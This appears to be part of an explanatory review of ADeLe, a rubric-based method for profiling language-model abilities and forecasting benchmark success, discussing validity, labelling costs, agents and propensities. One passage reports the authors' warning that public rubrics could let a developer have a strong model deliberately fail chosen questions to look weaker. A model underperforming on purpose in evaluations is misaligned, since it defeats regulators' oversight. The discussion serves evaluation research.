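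The Valencia group argues that correlated things can still be distinct. Height and weight are correlated, but some tall people are light. On this view, two scales are redundant only if nobody can write a question that is high on one and low on the other. This is a reasonable test of whether two concepts differ, but a weak test of whether they name two abilities in a model, since one underlying skill might serve for both.

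The team also removed scales and retrained the assessors that forecast success. The table gives their average AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Information given to the assessor | Familiar tasks | Left-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| All 18 scales and unguessability | 0.838 | 0.747 |
| The same, merged into 11 broad dimensions | 0.825 | 0.745 |
| The six most useful dimensions | 0.811 | 0.742 |
| Everything except atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.827 | 0.731 |
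| Only atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.742 | 0.644 |

Six dimensions predict success nearly as well as the full set, and on unfamiliar benchmarks the difference almost vanishes. The six are calibrating knowns and unknowns, formal-science knowledge, abstraction, logical reasoning, identifying relevant information, and unguessability, which isn't an ability. The last row is a bigger problem for AI testing in general, because three measures that have little to do with thinking predict success on familiar tasks fairly well. Zhou and colleagues see this as a fault of the benchmarks, in which familiarity, length and answer format affect the scores.

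One of their two replies to anyone who would drop the other scales is that different scales matter for predicting different model families. Logical reasoning is the second most important dimension for predicting the Llama models and the fifth for OpenAI's, but it isn't in the top ten for DeepSeek's, where natural-science knowledge and spatio-physical reasoning rank fourth and fifth. A shortlist that suits current models might therefore fail on future ones.

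This reply is weaker than it looks because of how the team measured importance. They shuffled the labels on one scale and recorded how much worse the forecasts became. If a second scale carries nearly the same information, the shuffling does little damage and the first scale looks unimportant. Logical reasoning may have dropped off DeepSeek's list simply because abstraction, which correlates closely with it, supplied much of the same information.

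The other reply is that current benchmarks barely test some abilities, such as mind modelling, which has only about 300 questions, so nobody should expect those scales to prove useful yet. For each scale, the team also took the questions on which its demand was at least as high as that of every other scale, and checked whether success fell as demand rose. It did for 17 of the 18 scales, all but spatio-physical reasoning, though the link was weak for mind modelling, everyday knowledge and social-science knowledge. A shortage of questions may well explain this. That shortage is a good reason to keep the scales in the rubrics, but also a reason not to put much weight on a model's scores on them.

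### Prediction and cause

In the preprint, Zhou and colleagues write that their method allows a "causal" explanation of why a model fails, namely that one of its abilities falls short of what the question demands. Under the strict definition of validity, they need to show this. Predictive success alone can't show it, since a label may predict failure merely because it correlates with the real cause. Sühr and colleagues stress the need for causal evidence in general but don't mention ADeLe.

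To see whether other labels predict just as well, Zhou and colleagues tried two existing taxonomies. Bloom's, from education, sorts learning goals into six levels from knowledge to evaluation. Miller and Tang's sorts the work people give to language models into six categories, such as summarising and retrieving information. The team also had GPT-4o rate each question's overall difficulty from 1 to 5, with and without a rubric.

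| Labels | Familiar tasks | Left-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| ADeLe | 0.838 | 0.747 |
| Bloom plus plain difficulty | 0.765 | 0.706 |
| Miller and Tang plus plain difficulty | 0.757 | 0.711 |
| Plain difficulty, no rubric | 0.729 | 0.699 |
| Difficulty with a rubric | 0.704 | 0.660 |
| Bloom | 0.659 | 0.582 |
| Miller and Tang | 0.659 | 0.558 |

(The supplementary information appears to swap the captions of its tables for left-out tasks and left-out benchmarks. The figures here follow the matching ADeLe results.)

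ADeLe has a clear lead on familiar tasks. It keeps that lead, scoring 0.827, even without the three dimensions that cover features such as whether a question is multiple choice or unusually long. So the labels contain information that a general impression of difficulty leaves out.

On left-out benchmarks, which are a better guide to new uses, ADeLe's lead over a single difficulty rating shrinks from 0.11 to 0.05. For two of the four DeepSeek models, the difficulty rating did slightly better than ADeLe. Much of what carries over to new material may therefore be general difficulty. The two taxonomies are also fairly weak comparisons, since neither was built to predict when a language model will fail. A harder test would compare ADeLe with a placebo made of 18 detailed rubrics for arbitrary features of a question, with no theory of ability behind them. If those rubrics predicted as well as ADeLe,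 its predictive success would not be evidence that its scales measure the abilities they name.

Sühr and colleagues recall how a check of this kind exposed a widespread problem in research on image-recognition networks. Researchers had judged heat maps of these networks by whether they looked like sensible explanations. Many of the methods for making the maps turned out to produce similar ones for networks with random weights.

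DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter model scores 61.8% on the easy half of OlymMATH and 13.3% on the hard half. Zhou and colleagues use ADeLe to attribute the drop to reasoning demands, which rise from mostly level 3 to mostly level 4. This explanation is plausible, but the demands on critical thinking also rise, and the hard problems are slightly longer and less familiar, so the comparison can't single out reasoning as the cause.

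To test whether the scales measure the abilities they name, researchers have to change one thing at a time. They could write pairs of questions that differ in a single demand, or train a model on spatial problems and see whether only its spatial ability rises. Sühr and colleagues note that AI researchers are better placed to do this than psychologists, because they can alter a model directly and start every test afresh. If training on one ability raised all 18 by similar amounts, it would seem much more likely that the scales all measure general difficulty.

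## Is the method practical, and what does it cost to label task demands?

Before ADeLe, capability-oriented evaluation stayed small because experts had to label every test item by hand. The people who checked GPT-4o's labels usually took 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 questions on one scale. At that pace, one person would need 2,900 to 5,800 hours to produce ADeLe's 289,944 labels, or about one and a half to three years of full-time work. Using GPT-4o to produce the labels replaced that labour with computing costs.

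### Who pays, and how often

Each label took a separate call to GPT-4o, with up to 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning. Zhou and colleagues give no price for this, but they explain which costs are one-time and which recur. They measure the computing needed to run models in GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour).

| Cost | When it falls | Size |
|---|---|---|
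| Writing and testing the rubrics | Once | A large investment of expert time |
| Labelling | Once per benchmark | 18 calls per question, plus several hours to a few days of expert work |
| Running a model on the collection | Once per model | A few GPU-hours for a small model, hundreds or thousands for a large one |
| Grading and drawing the curves | Once per model | A few processor-hours at most |
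| Training an assessor (optional) | Once per model | 4 seconds on a laptop processor |

Labelling is a one-time cost, so it matters less as an evaluator tests more models. The main recurring cost is running each model, which any test with 16,108 questions would require. Zhou and colleagues consider the burden light compared with the evaluations large developers and regulators already do. That is plausible, though they give no figures for those evaluations.

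ADeLe-Light, a cheaper version of ADeLe, has 6,179 questions, 38% of the full set. The team made it by randomly removing 90% of the questions whose demand levels were very close to those of their ten nearest neighbours. The 15 ability profiles barely changed. The team recommends the light version for checking models during development and the full one for final results.

Evaluators can also use a cheaper annotator. Labels from DeepSeek-V3 made the forecasts only slightly worse. Even labels from Llama-3.1-8B, which is small enough to run on one graphics card, gave an average AUROC of 0.803 on familiar tasks, compared with 0.838 for GPT-4o's labels.

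Bean, Seedat and colleagues (2025), none of whom worked on ADeLe, made labelling cheaper still in *Scales++*. They used 16 of ADeLe's scales to choose a small sample of a benchmark from which to estimate a model's full score. Labelling with GPT-4o took 16 calls per question, which they ran over the course of a week, so they trained a small network on 8,000 labelled prompts to imitate it. The network labelled 28,659 questions in under 20 minutes. With a sample of 0.5% of those questions, its labels gave estimates that were off by 2.4 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 for GPT-4o's labels and 2.7 for a random sample. The network's labels did no harm here, but this is not a demanding test of their quality, because a random sample did almost as well.

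GPT-4o can't remove the expense of tying the levels to how many people can answer a question. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) describes a way to do this without new tests on people. It takes questions with known human results, labels them with ADeLe's rubrics, and uses a language model to help estimate from those results how the world's population would do. This saves money, but the calibration depends partly on another language model's estimates.

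### When a forecast costs more than an answer

Zhou and colleagues compare the 4 seconds it takes to train their assessor with about 300 GPU-hours for its strongest rival, a fine-tuned Llama model. The comparison leaves out the labelling. The fine-tuned model can forecast from a new question straight away, but ADeLe's assessor first needs 18 labels. GPT-4o can use up to 18,000 tokens of reasoning to produce them, whereas Zhou and colleagues gave the nine models that don't reason at length only 2,000 tokens to answer a question.

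For a short question, then, it may be cheaper to ask the model and check the answer. This is a problem for routing, one of the uses that Zhou and colleagues suggest, in which a program sends each question to the model most likely to get it right. The shortlist of six dimensions, which predicted success nearly as well as the full set, would help because it would need only five calls, since a program can compute unguessability. Labelling makes more sense for long tasks, because judging the difficulty of a week-long programming project takes much less work than doing it.

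### Labelling real work

Task demands are harder to label for jobs than for benchmarks, because most jobs don't come as a list of questions. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo, ran into this problem when they tried to match AI systems to jobs in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026). They write that labelling workplace tasks directly is "rarely feasible". Either employees would have to rate their own tasks one by one, or a language model would need a dataset of those tasks, which doesn't exist for most roles.

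They therefore surveyed 410 employees in six lines of work. Each employee chose the five most important activities in their job and, for each one, divided 100 points among the five capabilities it most needed. The questionnaire took about half an hour.

This requires few resources, but it measures an ability's importance rather than its demand level. An employee who gives 40 points to memory hasn't told the researchers how good a memory the work requires. Researchers can use the resulting score to rank AI systems for an activity, but not to estimate the chance that one of them will succeed. Prunty and colleagues offer it as a way to decide what to pilot. This is a sensible compromise, but it gives up the kind of prediction the group designed ADeLe to make.

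Their work also shows that new rubrics need new checks. They wrote rubrics for a different list of 18 capabilities, including several kinds of memory, and had GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 3 Flash label about 19,500 benchmark questions. The two models' ratings were almost unrelated for attention with inhibitory control and for prospective memory (remembering to do something later), so the team dropped both capabilities. It then merged the other 16 into eight, because many of their demands rose and fell together.

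### Forecasts on new tasks and benchmarks

Evaluators mostly want forecasts for material the assessor has never seen. Zhou and colleagues tested such forecasts by leaving whole tasks, and then whole benchmarks, out of the training data. The table gives AUROC, on which random guessing scores 0.5.

| | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADeLe, average of 15 models | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
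| Fine-tuned Llama, average of 15 models | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| ADeLe on GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| ADeLe on Llama-3.1-405B | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| ADeLe on OpenAI's o1 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| ADeLe on DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter model | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.69 |

ADeLe's forecasts on new material are better than its rival's, but for reasoning models such as o1 they get much worse from new tasks to new benchmarks. Their predictive score falls by 0.05 to 0.12 for the six reasoning models and by at most 0.06 for the other nine. Since the leading models now reason at length, the average score of 0.75 probably overstates how well the method works for current systems.

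Calibration holds up better on new benchmarks, where the average gap between forecast and outcome is about 0.04, and below 0.02 for o1. The forecasts can therefore still help estimate how many questions o1 will get right, though they are much less useful for predicting which ones.

Zhou and colleagues blame the collection, whose 63 tasks leave many combinations of demands uncovered. Some benchmarks, such as the chemistry one, overlap little with the rest. The collection also has too few questions hard enough to make the best models fail. For example, the curves for quantitative reasoning use only 51 questions at level 5, compared with 1,390 for applied-science knowledge.

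They offer this as a hypothesis and have not tested it. They could test it by adding hard questions, retraining the assessors and checking whether the forecasts for o1 improve on benchmarks still held out of training. If the forecasts didn't improve, reasoning models would more likely be failing for reasons that the 18 scales don't capture, which a larger collection of questions would not fix.

### Newer models and agents

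ADeLe version 1.0 covers only text. It has no scale for navigation and nothing for images, sound or robots, and few of its questions involve acting over many steps. In May 2026, the project page still presented version 1.0 and the original 15 models, none newer than early 2025.

Running a 2026 model on the collection would be easy, but the result could be hard to interpret. The fitted curve has to reach zero at an imaginary level 20. If a model answers nearly everything correctly up to level 5, its ability must lie somewhere between 5 and 20, and the data would barely narrow that range. Its ability score would then depend heavily on the level 20 endpoint, which the team chose for convenience.

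For version 2.0, Zhou and colleagues propose harder questions and a second set of rubrics that would divide the current top level into levels 5 to 10 and above. Finding the harder questions may be the difficult part. In Prunty and colleagues' more recent collection, no question reaches level 5 on any of the eight merged capabilities, and few reach level 4.

ADeLe's scales are still somewhat useful with newer models. Bean and colleagues tested six, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of extremely difficult questions. Using the scales to choose 1% of the questions, they estimated the full scores to within 3.5 percentage points on average, compared with 5.3 for a random 1%. They did not, however, draw up ability profiles of the models.

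Agents, which use tools and work through many steps, are a bigger challenge. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, forecast the success of coding agents on four benchmarks. Like Zhou and colleagues, they had a language model rate each task against rubrics, but they wrote their own 15 rubrics and combined the ratings with item response theory. Their AUROC was between 0.74 and 0.84 on new tasks, and 0.70 and 0.74 on two new benchmarks. These figures aren't comparable to ADeLe's, though they are similar, because Ge and colleagues rank results from many agents together, so knowing only which agents are better gives an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.73 on new tasks.

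Their more important finding is that ratings work better when the annotator sees more than the problem statement. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, ratings based on the problem statement alone gave 0.79. The figure rose to 0.85 when the annotating language model could also see the code, the tests and a correct solution. An agent's success also depended on its scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. A version of ADeLe for agents would probably have to label the whole working environment as well as the request, and profile each combination of model and scaffold.

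A single run of an agent on SWE-bench Verified costs $350 to $500 on average. *PACE* (2026) explores a cheaper alternative, replacing the agent test with a well-chosen selection of questions from ordinary question sets. This might work if an agent's success depends on capabilities that those questions already measure.

### Dangerous capabilities and tendencies

A safety institute usually has narrower questions than ADeLe is built to answer, such as whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen or break into a company's network. ADeLe has no scale for either. A high ability in natural-science knowledge might justify a closer look, but real help with a pathogen also depends on practical laboratory advice and on whether the model's safeguards hold. The rubrics could still help check a specialised test, for example to see whether a hacking test mostly demands knowledge or reasoning.

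Public rubrics also create a risk for regulators. Zhou and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer could use them to choose which questions a strong model should get wrong, so that it has the believable profile of a weaker model.

Institutes must also judge a model's propensities, or what it tends to do. The group addresses this in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), which starts from the observation that more of a capability is always better for a task, whereas a propensity can be too strong or too weak. For example, a model might have to choose between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is best because it is worth $15 on average, compared with $10 for the first and $5 for the third. A model that is too cautious takes the $10, and a reckless one goes for the $500.

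Each question therefore gets a band of suitable propensities instead of one demand level:

P(success) = *A* · σ(*a*(*θ* − *l*)) · σ(*a*(*u* − *θ*))

Here *θ* is the model's propensity, *l* and *u* are the ends of the band, *a* is the steepness and σ is the standard logistic function. The factor *A* makes success certain in the middle of the band. The team also makes the curve steeper for narrow bands, which keeps the chance of success near one half at each end. If a question has no upper limit, the last factor becomes 1 and the formula turns into an ordinary capability curve.

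Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote rubrics running from −3 to +3 for four traits: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, extraversion, and answering beyond one's knowledge. For each trait they made about 250 easy multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4.1 labelled the bands. They instructed 12 models to show each trait to seven different degrees and checked whether the measured propensity followed the instructions. The correlation was 0.9 or higher in 37 of 48 combinations of model and trait. For extraversion, only four of the 12 models reached that figure.

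This is better evidence than correlation alone, because the researchers changed one thing and the measurement changed with it. But how a model behaves when instructed to be reckless shows little about how it behaves without that instruction. The team also measured the models without instructions and found, for example, that Llama 3.2 strongly favoured risk.

They also tested whether propensities improve forecasts of correct answers. On six benchmarks from ADeLe's collection, adding three propensities to the 18 demand scales raised AUROC by 0.019 when the benchmark was new, with gains for 10 of the 12 models. On familiar benchmarks the gain was only 0.0015, which could easily be chance. (OpenAI funds Hernández-Orallo's research programme, and a Microsoft grant supported this project.)

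The improvement on new benchmarks is small, but that is where ADeLe most needs to improve. For a safety institute, the larger problem is that none of the four traits is deception, sabotage or seeking power. The forecasts are also still about whether an answer is correct, not whether an action is harmful. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more in long tasks and social settings, which they leave to future work.

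### The alternatives

METR, which tests AI agents, reports an AI system's time horizon, the time skilled people need for tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing. Epoch AI, a research group, publishes a Capabilities Index, which uses item response theory to combine many benchmark results into a single score for each model.

| | Main cost | Explanation of failures | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
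| ADeLe | Labels, and a run of 16,108 questions | Compares 18 abilities with 18 demands | Success on single questions |
| Time horizon | Timing people and running agents on long tasks | The task was too long | Success on similar tasks of a given length |
| Capabilities Index | Collecting benchmark scores | The benchmark was too hard overall | Scores on benchmarks in the index |

In a post urging others to adopt the method, the ADeLe team at Microsoft and elsewhere objects that METR's measure and Epoch's index each reduce a model to one number. They compare METR's measure to their own volume scale, which also concerns how long a task takes people. They also object that the scale of Epoch's index shifts as new models and benchmarks enter the calculation. They also discuss the OECD's indicators, which are simpler because experts assign the levels, but which don't come from test results.

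The objection to Epoch's index is fair if one wants to know why a model fails, but a single score may be enough for tracking overall progress. The objection to METR is weaker, because ADeLe's evidence that one dimension predicts too little comes from written questions, for which GPT-4o estimated the time, while METR times people on real tasks. Ge and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that a task's estimated difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of the time people need, so that time may be a good guide to difficulty in software work. Someone deciding whether to give an agent a day's programming to do unsupervised would currently learn more from a time horizon than from an ADeLe profile.
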